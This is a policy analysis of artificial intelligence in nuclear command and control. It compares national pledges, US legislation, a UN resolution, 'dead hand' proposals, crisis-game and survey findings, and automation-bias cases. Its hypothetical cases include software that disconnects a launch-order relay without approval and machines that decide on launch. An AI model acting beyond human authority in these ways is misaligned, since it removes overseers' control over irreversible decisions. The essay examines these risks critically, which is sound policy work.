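The Trump administration's report to the 2026 NPT conference promises a human in the loop "in all cases" but drops the 2022 policy's phrase "all actions critical to". Omitting "critical" might extend the promise to every step that informs the president, however minor, while omitting "all actions" might mean that only one person is required somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association treats the statement as reaffirming the 2022 policy, which is probably what the administration intended.

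Russia's wording is looser, since people can play a decisive role while machines do nearly everything else. By most accounts even Perimeter would meet this standard, because its duty officers decide whether to fire. Russia also opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. The objection is fair, but "decisive role" is no clearer.

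In a November 2025 white paper, China added that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can be responsible for a machine's action without having approved it.

India's foreign secretary spoke in February 2026 of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which could include decisions to raise the alert level or move warheads. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that in October an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told a UN committee only that people should decide whether to use the weapons. Pakistan formally went further by endorsing, along with the United States, Britain and France, the Blueprint for Action, the outcome of a 2024 summit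 on military AI in South Korea. The Blueprint repeats almost exactly the 2022 wording about informing and executing decisions.

Britain had already promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The promise did not rule out using AI in those systems.

These remain separate national promises. The 2026 NPT conference might have combined them, but it ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

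### The decision to use, and the actions around it

In Blair's timeline of an American launch, the president takes about half a minute to choose an option and prove his or her identity. Taken literally, a promise of human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons covers little more than this half-minute and the deliberation before it. A government could keep this promise and still let machines assess the warning, draft the options, write the launch message and send it to the crews. On the six-level scale, this wording rules out level 6, where an AI decides on launch, but allows level 5, where an AI transmits or executes the order.

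The 2022 wording covers much more of the schedule. "Informing" includes the satellite data, the warning teams' reports and the briefing on options, and "executing" includes the launch message and the crews' actions. The American version also covers decisions to end nuclear use, so a machine could not on its own call off a strike the president had ordered.

The 2022 promise covers only "critical" actions, and the published wording does not list them. The word must exclude many steps that run without a person's approval, because nuclear systems already included such steps when the three governments made the promise. For example, the filtering that engineers added after the Thule false alarm rejected echoes from the moon without an officer approving each one. Each government can therefore classify almost any new use of AI as helpful but not critical.

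The narrow wording leaves less room for argument about what it covers. It is fairly clear when a machine has decided to use a nuclear weapon, at least if no president has given an order. The broad wording would prevent more of the plausible failures, but only if someone defines what it includes.

### Section 1638

The United States has also put a promise about AI into a statute. Section 1638 of its defence act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, states that it is American policy that the use of AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the three ways in which this might happen:

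- through the functionality of weapons systems;
- through "the validation of communications from command authorities", meaning the checks that an order is genuine;
- by weakening the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so the requirement would exclude an arrangement in which a launch went ahead unless an officer stopped it. Section 1638 is therefore stricter than the Biden–Xi statement on what happens after the president decides, but it covers much less of what happens before. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications as long as people give the final authorisation.

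The section also has less legal force than its place in a statute suggests. It is titled "Sense of Congress", a form Congress uses to express an opinion, according to the entry for the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The key verb is "should", and the policy sentence does not prohibit any particular system.

### Resolution 80/23

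On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands that people maintain "control and oversight" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks these states to tell international forums, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, how they carry out the policies.

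The Assembly applied the demand to entire systems, so as worded it covers a warning satellite or an undersea cable as well as the president's decision. But "oversight" is a modest requirement, and a person who supervises a program and can switch it off might meet that requirement.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

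Mennesson and Harjani (2026) collected the states' explanations in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out nuclear risks from AI beyond NC3 and ignored differences in how states run NC3 and how much they disclose.

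The objection about benefits is accurate, since the Assembly mentioned opportunities for AI in verifying disarmament but none in making warning or communications safer. Still, a state that only wanted a more balanced text could have abstained, as China did. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, argues that the major nuclear-armed states were avoiding future commitments that might constrain them.

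The United States also had a broader reason for its opposition. On the same day in November 2025 that a UN committee approved this text, the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation feared "a global governance regime" for AI. The votes are therefore weak evidence that any of these states wants a machine to decide on launch, and better evidence that they want to keep using AI elsewhere in NC3 without other countries setting the terms.

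The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026, but it is unclear whether a successor resolution followed. Coverage of that autumn's session includes India's speech and a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, but no new vote on AI in nuclear command. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported on 5 December that, at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states had called for full human control of the weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

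### The launch ban in the 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stronger rule in the annual defence bill. It would ban using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

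Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would ban AI from nuclear targeting. The committee did not include this ban. The difference matters because choosing targets is part of drawing up strike options, which happens well before anyone decides to launch.

The committee largely followed the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's version of the ban binds the defence secretary "except as may be provided in another statute". This exception adds little because Congress can always replace one law with another, but it signals that the ban need not be permanent.

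Coons and Reed treat nuclear launch differently from other uses of force. According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), human oversight and a manual override are necessary "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". Their bill would let the defence secretary field a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. This exemption does not extend to the nuclear launch ban, so greater reliability would not be enough to lift it.

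The bill would also put an existing Pentagon rule into law. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but *Arms Control Today* notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The committee added some detail, such as ways for operators to intervene, manual fail-safes and records of how a system selects targets.

Despite these requirements, the committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. The table of contents of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists a strategy for using AI to find and repair software flaws faster.

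The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Senate Democrats blocked debate on it in July, in a vote of 50 to 46, because they objected to the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill 216 to 212. On 17 November, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that both bills would expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress did not finish. If the bills expire, the launch ban might well return, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

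### Three test cases

Three hypothetical programs show where the rules differ. The first reads satellite detections and discards those it classes as sunlight before an officer sees them. The second drafts strike options, including targets, which a planner reviews before they reach the president. The third, without approval, disconnects a relay on a network that carries launch orders because the relay's traffic looks like an intrusion, but an engineer can reconnect it.

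| Rule or proposal | Filters warnings | Drafts strike options | Disconnects a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of "the decision to use" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" | Depends on what is critical | Allowed if the planner's review is enough | Depends on what is critical |
| Section 1638 | Probably consistent | Probably consistent | Doubtful if it interferes with checks on orders |
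| Resolution 80/23 | Allowed with oversight | Allowed with oversight | Allowed with oversight |
| Senate committee's launch ban | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gillibrand's targeting ban | Probably allowed | Probably banned | Allowed |

The warning filter is the hardest case for the 2022 promise. If it wrongly discards a real missile, the president may lose several minutes of warning, so its work seems critical to informing the president's decision. A government could reply that ground radars would still detect the missile. It could also redesign the filter to label doubtful detections and leave officers to reject them. People can review about seven detections a day, the rate of routine conferences in 1979 and 1980, but a modern satellite may produce far too many raw signals for people to review.

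Whether the program that drafts options complies depends on the planner who checks its targets. That check might take a day or, in a crisis, a minute, and the public promises set no minimum time. They also do not address how strongly a list of options can influence the president's choice. Gillibrand's proposal is the only measure here that would probably prevent a machine from drawing up the targets, but if it defined targeting broadly enough, it would also rule out a program that helped planners find mistakes.

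Whether disconnecting the relay is critical to executing a presidential decision could change from one minute to the next. It is minor maintenance on a quiet day when several other routes are available, but it is critical if a submarine is waiting for an order and the other routes have failed. The program may not have the information to distinguish these situations. Operators could require approval for all disconnections, or only during a crisis or when few routes remain, but approval takes time that an intruder could use.

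Section 1638 may be more relevant to the relay than to the other two programs, because it mentions the validation of communications. A program that cuts an ordinary link probably does not affect validation, but one that determines which messages are genuine, or isolates the equipment that checks them, clearly might. The more permissive Coons–Reed bill exempts non-lethal cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons from its policy and review requirements, so those requirements probably would not apply to the relay program.

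### What binds, and what anyone could check

The national statements are political promises that no court could enforce. Mennesson and Harjani point out that resolution 80/23 is not legally binding either, although it uses the word "demands". Section 1638 is in a statute, but it expresses a policy without creating a clear duty. Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon's staff, but the department can rewrite it, and it covers weapons, not warning software or communications networks in general. The Senate committee's ban would bind the department if Congress enacted it, but it covers only the last decision.

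It would be very difficult for one state to verify another's compliance with any of these rules. It can count missile silos by satellite but cannot see what software a command centre runs. An inspector who examined the code could learn how to attack it, and the owner could replace it after the inspector left. ORF reports that non-nuclear states see this uncertainty as a danger in itself, since rivals who cannot tell how far the others have taken the use of AI in nuclear command may assume the worst.

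The narrower rules are somewhat easier to check. A state could show visitors that two officers have to turn keys before a missile launches, which is roughly what section 1638 would require by "positive human actions". The visitors would still need to know that there was no other way to launch the missile. To check the 2022 promise, they would have to follow the warning data from the satellite to the president and find out what each person along the way could see and reject, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow.

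Congress is better placed to check the American system because it can demand secret information. The Coons–Reed bill would require annual reports until 2037, and the committee's version would create a record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to confirm that the systems it covers work against an adversary who adapts. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

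## Whether a state would let a machine decide to launch

At level 6, a machine rather than an authorised leader decides to fire. Nuclear forces already automate many tasks short of that, including the rapid retargeting of missiles, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). No nuclear-armed state admits to reaching level 6, and several have promised not to. But governments can drop their promises, and a few strategists think the United States should build a system that could launch by itself.

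### The case for an automatic response

The best-known proposal comes from two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. Their argument has four premises:

1. Warning time is shrinking. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, compared with about 30 for a land-based ballistic missile. Stealthy cruise missiles are slower, but radars may miss them.
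2. An attack could kill the president or cut the president off from the forces. An enemy might use cruise missiles first, to destroy critical parts of the command system.
3. Doubtful retaliation deters less. An enemy who thinks the United States may not manage to respond has less to fear from striking first.
4. A machine would respond more surely, because it could detect an attack, select a response and send the orders faster than a president and advisers could.

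The president would approve a set of responses in advance. The AI would then detect an attack, choose the appropriate response and direct the forces to carry it out. Perimeter, by most accounts, waits for nuclear explosions and then hands authority to duty officers, whereas the American system would act on its own assessment of weapons still in flight.

Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to this than their title suggests. They list three alternatives: missiles moved by road and rail that could survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence shows an attack is coming, and American missiles placed close enough to Russia and China to shorten those countries' warning time too, which might lead them to negotiate. They say their main concern is not which option the United States picks.

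Five years later they added detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would work through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and remind the president of the response chosen for the scenario closest to the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy about the switch. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on what the sensors showed, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

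Lowther and McGiffin are only partly right that this avoids giving AI the authority to decide. The president has already decided how to respond to an attack, but the machine still decides whether the country is under attack. Petrov had to make that judgment in 1983, when his screens showed five missiles.

One precedent for automating the use of nuclear weapons is a device that early B-52 bombers reportedly carried. It would detonate the bomber's nuclear bombs if enemy defences disabled the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. But the device only finished a mission that people had ordered, and it did not have to judge whether a war had begun.

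### Problems with the premises

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the first premise. Russia's Avangard is a glider that separates from a long-range missile and manoeuvres towards its target. It is slower than an ordinary warhead over long distances, so O'Brien thinks leaders would have more time, not less. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says instead that such gliders evade sensors until they are close, leaving leaders less than ten minutes.

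Both could be partly right. Infrared satellites should detect the launch as usual, but a glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars would pick it up later. The president might have more time after the first alert and less after radar confirmation. A machine could not supply the missing radar data, so if it fired before radar detected the glider, it would be relying on satellites alone.

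Cruise missiles fired from near the coast are a more serious problem. O'Brien accepts that they are hard to detect but points out that Washington has been exposed to them since the Cold War. That long exposure does not make the danger small, but a machine could not respond before impact either if no sensor detected the missile.

Speed also matters less than the proposal assumes, because American submarines could retaliate hours or days after an attack. O'Brien suggests giving their commanders letters of last resort, as Britain does, adding mobile command posts, and refuelling the president's aircraft in mid-air. These measures would help ease the fear that an attack might kill or isolate the president.

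The fourth premise treats two kinds of certainty as one. A machine may be more certain to retaliate without being more certain that an attack is real. O'Brien argues that before and during a war an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and attack the networks that carry their readings. By contrast, a program that plays the board game Go always has accurate information about where the pieces are. AI has become much better at handling ambiguous information since O'Brien wrote, but AI Frontiers still lists deliberate manipulation as an obstacle in 2026, along with the lack of data from a real nuclear war.

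Requiring several algorithms to agree would help only if they failed for different reasons. Programs of different designs might all make the same mistake when reading the same satellite image of sunlit clouds. If the programs disagreed, the system would refer the decision to people, which would bring back the delay that automation was meant to remove.

The less likely a surprise attack already is, the less automation can reduce the risk and the more reliable the machine has to be. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and that automation would halve it. Automation then lowers the total risk of nuclear war only if the machine launches by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. Alarms led to four American threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, a rate of about 2.7 a year. At that rate, the machine would have to get fewer than one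 in 5,300 such alarms wrong, though a machine that leaders switched on only in crises would face fewer alarms.

### A crisis game in which players automated

People sometimes propose automation when they fear losing control of their weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a three-hour crisis game played by 580 people in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour incited an uprising in the disputed territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

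The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. In one group, teams learned that the neighbour had a cyber weapon that would probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons. In another, the teams had such a weapon themselves. Both sides had one in the third group, and neither did in the fourth.

The vulnerable teams did not rush to use their nuclear weapons before they lost them. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of those teams had a cyber weapon of their own. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use.

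But Schneider and colleagues found that many teams tried to get around the vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or by automating the launch. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its forces as a warning to the neighbour. Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war, even a conventional one.

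It is unclear how many teams chose a machine, because the researchers give no count and discuss automation together with predelegation. In an article republished by Reader Supported News as *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Schneider told a journalist that players in many games wanted algorithms to determine when to retaliate. The players were usually vague about how this would work, and nobody established whether a state could build such a system before the crisis ended.

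The game also made automation look better than it probably would in reality. As Schneider and colleagues acknowledge, a single cyber weapon could disable a whole arsenal only if the state had a very centralised command system with few backups. About 16 per cent of the players had nuclear expertise, and none had to persuade generals, risk losing real power or live with the consequences of automating. The results are therefore better evidence of what worried people will propose than of what a government would build.

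### Automated threats as coercion

A leader might also want an automatic system in order to win a confrontation. Nuclear threats against another nuclear-armed state are hard to make believable, because carrying them out would probably bring devastating retaliation. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has a good chance of winning. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that automated launch could have a similar effect, because a computer will not hold back from a suicidal launch unless someone programs it to.

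They tested this on British respondents with a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other Russian AI systems will launch automatically if they detect the NATO attack. In both versions British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is switched on.

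Respondents in the first and second groups each read one version. For the second group, the researchers removed a sentence that might have exaggerated the contrast by saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order, because there were too few of them to divide into groups.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Belief that Russia might launch by accident |
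|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39 per cent in both versions | About 9 points lower | No statistically significant difference |

In the first sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. But 42 to 47 per cent supported defying Putin in either case, so automation made the threat somewhat more effective but not decisive.

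The MPs' answers are harder to explain. Automation made them less willing to defy Putin, although they did not think it made a launch any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure how likely a launch was with an unfamiliar machine, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Some MPs may also have answered differently because they saw the two versions side by side and assumed the difference was supposed to matter, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research to defend this design.

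Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience, that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first sample clearly showed both effects.

The experiment uses a survey to measure how the target of a threat might react. Cabinet ministers with real missiles pointed at them might behave differently from the MPs who filled it in. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about whether a Russian leader would accept the risks of such a system. The public's fear of accidents might make the threat more effective, but the leader making the threat would face the same risk.

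### Why leaders would probably refuse

AI Frontiers argues that leaders will refuse to let AI decide on a launch mainly because they want to keep power. A president who would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court judge is very unlikely to let one start a nuclear war. An elected leader who proposed it might also lose office, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has sole authority to order a launch, and the armed forces are using AI partly to direct operations more closely from Beijing. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions, but this is weak evidence because a military would be unlikely to publish requests for its most secret project.

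The argument from power works well against a machine that could overrule a living leader, but less well against one that acts only after the leader is dead and has no power left to lose. A leader who fears a coup might prefer such a machine to predelegation, which gives generals some control over nuclear weapons while the leader is alive. China's rule that one person decides would not necessarily rule out such a machine either, because that person could choose its instructions.

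Senior officers also seem to oppose it. The journalist Joshua Keating told Lawfare that several former heads of US Strategic Command were adamant about keeping a human in the loop. Officers who approved an automatic system would risk disgrace if it made a mistake. O'Brien cites a related principle from a 1970s IBM training document, that a computer should never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. But fear of blame can also push a duty officer to follow the machine, because wrongly overruling it may be harder to defend than wrongly following it.

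States with nuclear-armed submarines have less reason to risk letting a machine decide to launch, as long as the submarines stay hidden. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials disagree about how long they will. Chris McGuire, who worked on Russian nuclear forces at the State Department, doubts that anyone can count on hiding such large vessels from better sensors and AI over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at the National Security Council, does not think that submarines will become easy to detect soon.

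If submarines did become easy to find, the pressure to automate would increase. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest that states that feared a rival's AI could disable their weapons might spread launch authority among more people, or build systems that launched automatically unless someone regularly sent a coded cancellation. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous and are unsure that AI could disable an arsenal so easily. With the cancellation system, a broken communications link like the one that put American bombers on alert in 1961 could start a war.

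### American and Russian incentives

McGuire argues in ChinaTalk that the United States would gain very little from automating the decision to launch, because American leaders are confident that their forces will obey a valid order and have planned extensively for an attack that kills the president. McGuire thinks Russia built an automated system because it has a less professional military and does not trust its people to use the weapons when ordered.

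This probably explains only part of the difference. With Perimeter, Moscow needs to trust fewer people, but it still has to trust the system's duty officers. The Soviet Union also had reason to fear a sudden attack on its leaders, whether or not it trusted its officers.

Vaddi's objection applies to any country. Whether to use nuclear weapons is a political decision, which depends on what the enemy's leaders and people will do next and on what the president is trying to achieve. If it were only a matter of calculation, governments could have fed their war plans into a computer long ago. The same objection applies to a list of responses that a president chooses soon after taking office. A president might choose full retaliation for an attack on missile silos and then, three years later, face a strike on a single silo that the enemy's leaders insist was an accident. Carrying out the response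 on the list that most closely matches the attack could be disastrous.

McGuire is firmest about the first use of nuclear weapons. McGuire expects that once the weapons are in flight, leaders will delegate decisions and AI may make many of them, possibly including some about further nuclear strikes. A state that refused to automate the start of a nuclear war might therefore still reach level 6 during one.

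### A small arsenal facing a stronger enemy

The case for automation should be strongest for a state with few weapons, no reliable submarines and an enemy that could kill its leader. Schwartz and Horowitz note that leaders without a secure means of retaliation might see automation as a way to deter such an attack. North Korea is the closest real example. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* quotes a clause in the country's 2022 law under which a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers Kim Jong Un's command and control.

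A new version of North Korea's constitution followed in 2026. The historian Andrei Lankov, quoted in The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, calls the American and Israeli attacks that killed much of Iran's leadership a "wake-up call". He adds that automatic retaliation may already have been North Korean policy, as the 2022 law suggests.

The "automatic" nuclear strike in North Korea's constitution still seems to leave the decision to people. According to Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, the constitution lets Kim delegate nuclear use to a command whose members he appoints. Those officers would presumably follow a plan he had approved. North Korea therefore appears to have chosen predelegation in the case where a state should be most tempted to use a machine, which is some evidence that states will refuse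 to let a machine decide to launch.

A small state also has good reasons not to trust a machine. It would probably have fewer satellites and radars than its enemy, so the machine would have less data to check an alarm against. A mistaken launch would probably lead to the state being destroyed. North Korea's clause would be especially hard to automate. A program can test whether a communications link is dead, but an attack could "endanger" command and control in many ways, including a conventional air raid or a cyberattack on one headquarters.

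The greater danger for such a state may be that it fires too early. Schneider argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that even a small change, such as new doubts about its control over its forces, might lead North Korea to strike first. She found no such effect in her game, but the two states in it were equally strong. If she is right, a more dependable way to retaliate could make North Korea less likely to strike first. Yarynich made the same argument for Perimeter, and it would apply to hidden missiles or trusted officers as well as to a machine.

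### A state that only claims to have automated

A leader could try to get the benefit without the risk by announcing an automatic system while secretly keeping control. The British experiment did not test this, because respondents were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a doubtful claim could help if the target thinks it might be true. How much it helps would depend on the stakes, the state's technology and the leader's reputation for taking risks.

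Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target thinks a leader has a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a threat and a machine would have a 90 per cent chance. If the target also thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the machine exists and is on, its estimate of the overall chance of a launch rises from 10 to 30 per cent. A leader might therefore find the bluff attractive.

A leader would find it hard to convince rivals that a computer controls the decision to launch. A test could show that the computer can launch a missile, but not that the leader has connected it to the nuclear forces or given up the power to switch it off. The threat is most believable without an off switch, and a leader who guards power closely is the least likely to give one up. Rivals who understand this may assume that the leader is still in control and treat the threat like any other.

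For the same reason, an announcement is poor evidence that a state has reached level 6. But its rivals might not risk treating the announcement as a bluff, and some would try to disable the system before it could fire. In the second scenario of the crisis game, 82 per cent of the teams that had a cyber weapon and no vulnerability of their own used it against the neighbour's nuclear command. If the neighbour had only been bluffing about letting a machine decide to launch, such an attack would have hit the network through which its leaders still controlled their weapons.

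## How AI can shape a nuclear decision that people still make

A government can keep the launch decision for people and still let AI influence it, because leaders act on what warning teams, planners and advisers tell them, and those people may use AI. Decision-support software sorts information, makes forecasts or proposes options for the person who decides. It needs level 3 access, which most of the promises about human control allow. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect AI to become a significant input to leaders' decisions about war, even though governments have rejected letting AI make those decisions.

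### What American commanders want from AI

Strategic Command wants AI mainly for speed. In November 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its head, imagined a president asking how the military could carry out a particular order. Cotton wanted to be able to promise an answer in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that he wanted AI to process surveillance data that would otherwise go unused and to track the state of the forces, but never to make the decision. In March 2025, according to Shanahan, Cotton told a Senate committee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making".

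Air Force and Space Force officers described other uses at a conference in 2025. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict when equipment would need maintenance and to spot trends in adversaries' activity. Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the Air Force command that runs the bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. A program that selects the route and sends the message does more than advise, and it has level 5 access, although it has no influence on what the message contains.

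Neuman's two main points are hard to reconcile. Neuman said that when signals are going in many directions and some are compromised, a human operator could not tell which route was safe, so AI would have to choose. But Neuman also said that a person must stay in the loop to make sure the data is right, because corrupted data could produce a bad output that nobody recognised. If operators cannot judge the routes without the AI, it is unclear how they would notice that it had chosen a bad one.

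### How far integration had gone by late 2026

The software already in use is fairly simple. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that human operators interpret the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* says that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, though it does not name the systems. Shanahan, by contrast, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. These sources may define AI differently, since engineers have automated the sorting of radar signals for decades and some people would now call that AI.

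Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor at Strategic Command, said in a DefenseScoop interview that the command was increasingly using AI and machine learning to speed up planning (republished in Spanish as Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes*). The examples in the interview are mostly about moving forces and supplies. They do not show that AI drafts nuclear strike options, which would be a much more sensitive use.

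Several more ambitious systems were still plans or prototypes:

- In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. Agahi says it would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile.
- In August 2026 the Air Force wanted a single AI interface for maintenance data on its Minuteman III missiles, which was scattered across about 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*.
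- In September 2026 the Pentagon's office for commercial technology asked companies for software that would combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into a single picture of space and missile threats.

The last of these comes closest to the warning that a president would receive. The Defense Innovation Unit's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is for alerts with confidence scores, ideally within two seconds of the data arriving and at most within five. The alerts should work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop or in automated workflows. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects the request to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where crews had to decide quickly which missiles and drones to use scarce interceptors against. The first use may therefore be missile defence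 rather than nuclear warning, but both rely on the same kinds of sensors.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon's integration of AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work, although work on the cybersecurity of NC3 continued. Old equipment may be another obstacle. General Stephen Davis, who commands the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, told the Senate that the president's NC3 systems "are built on Cold War-era architecture" (Davis (2026), in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*).

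### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong output, such as a false missile track, or to overlook a real problem because the machine has not flagged it. In nuclear warning, the first error could contribute to a mistaken launch and the second to a missed attack.

Writers on automation bias often cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when its captain fired, about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The crew had identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

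The Vincennes case is a weaker example of automation bias than many accounts suggest. The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, and they blamed stress and the crew's tendency to fit new information to the attack they expected. The crew would have done better to trust the computer's altitude readings. The case still matters for nuclear warning, because correct data on a screen did not help people who were under pressure and had already made up their minds.

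The Patriot air-defence system is a clearer example. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

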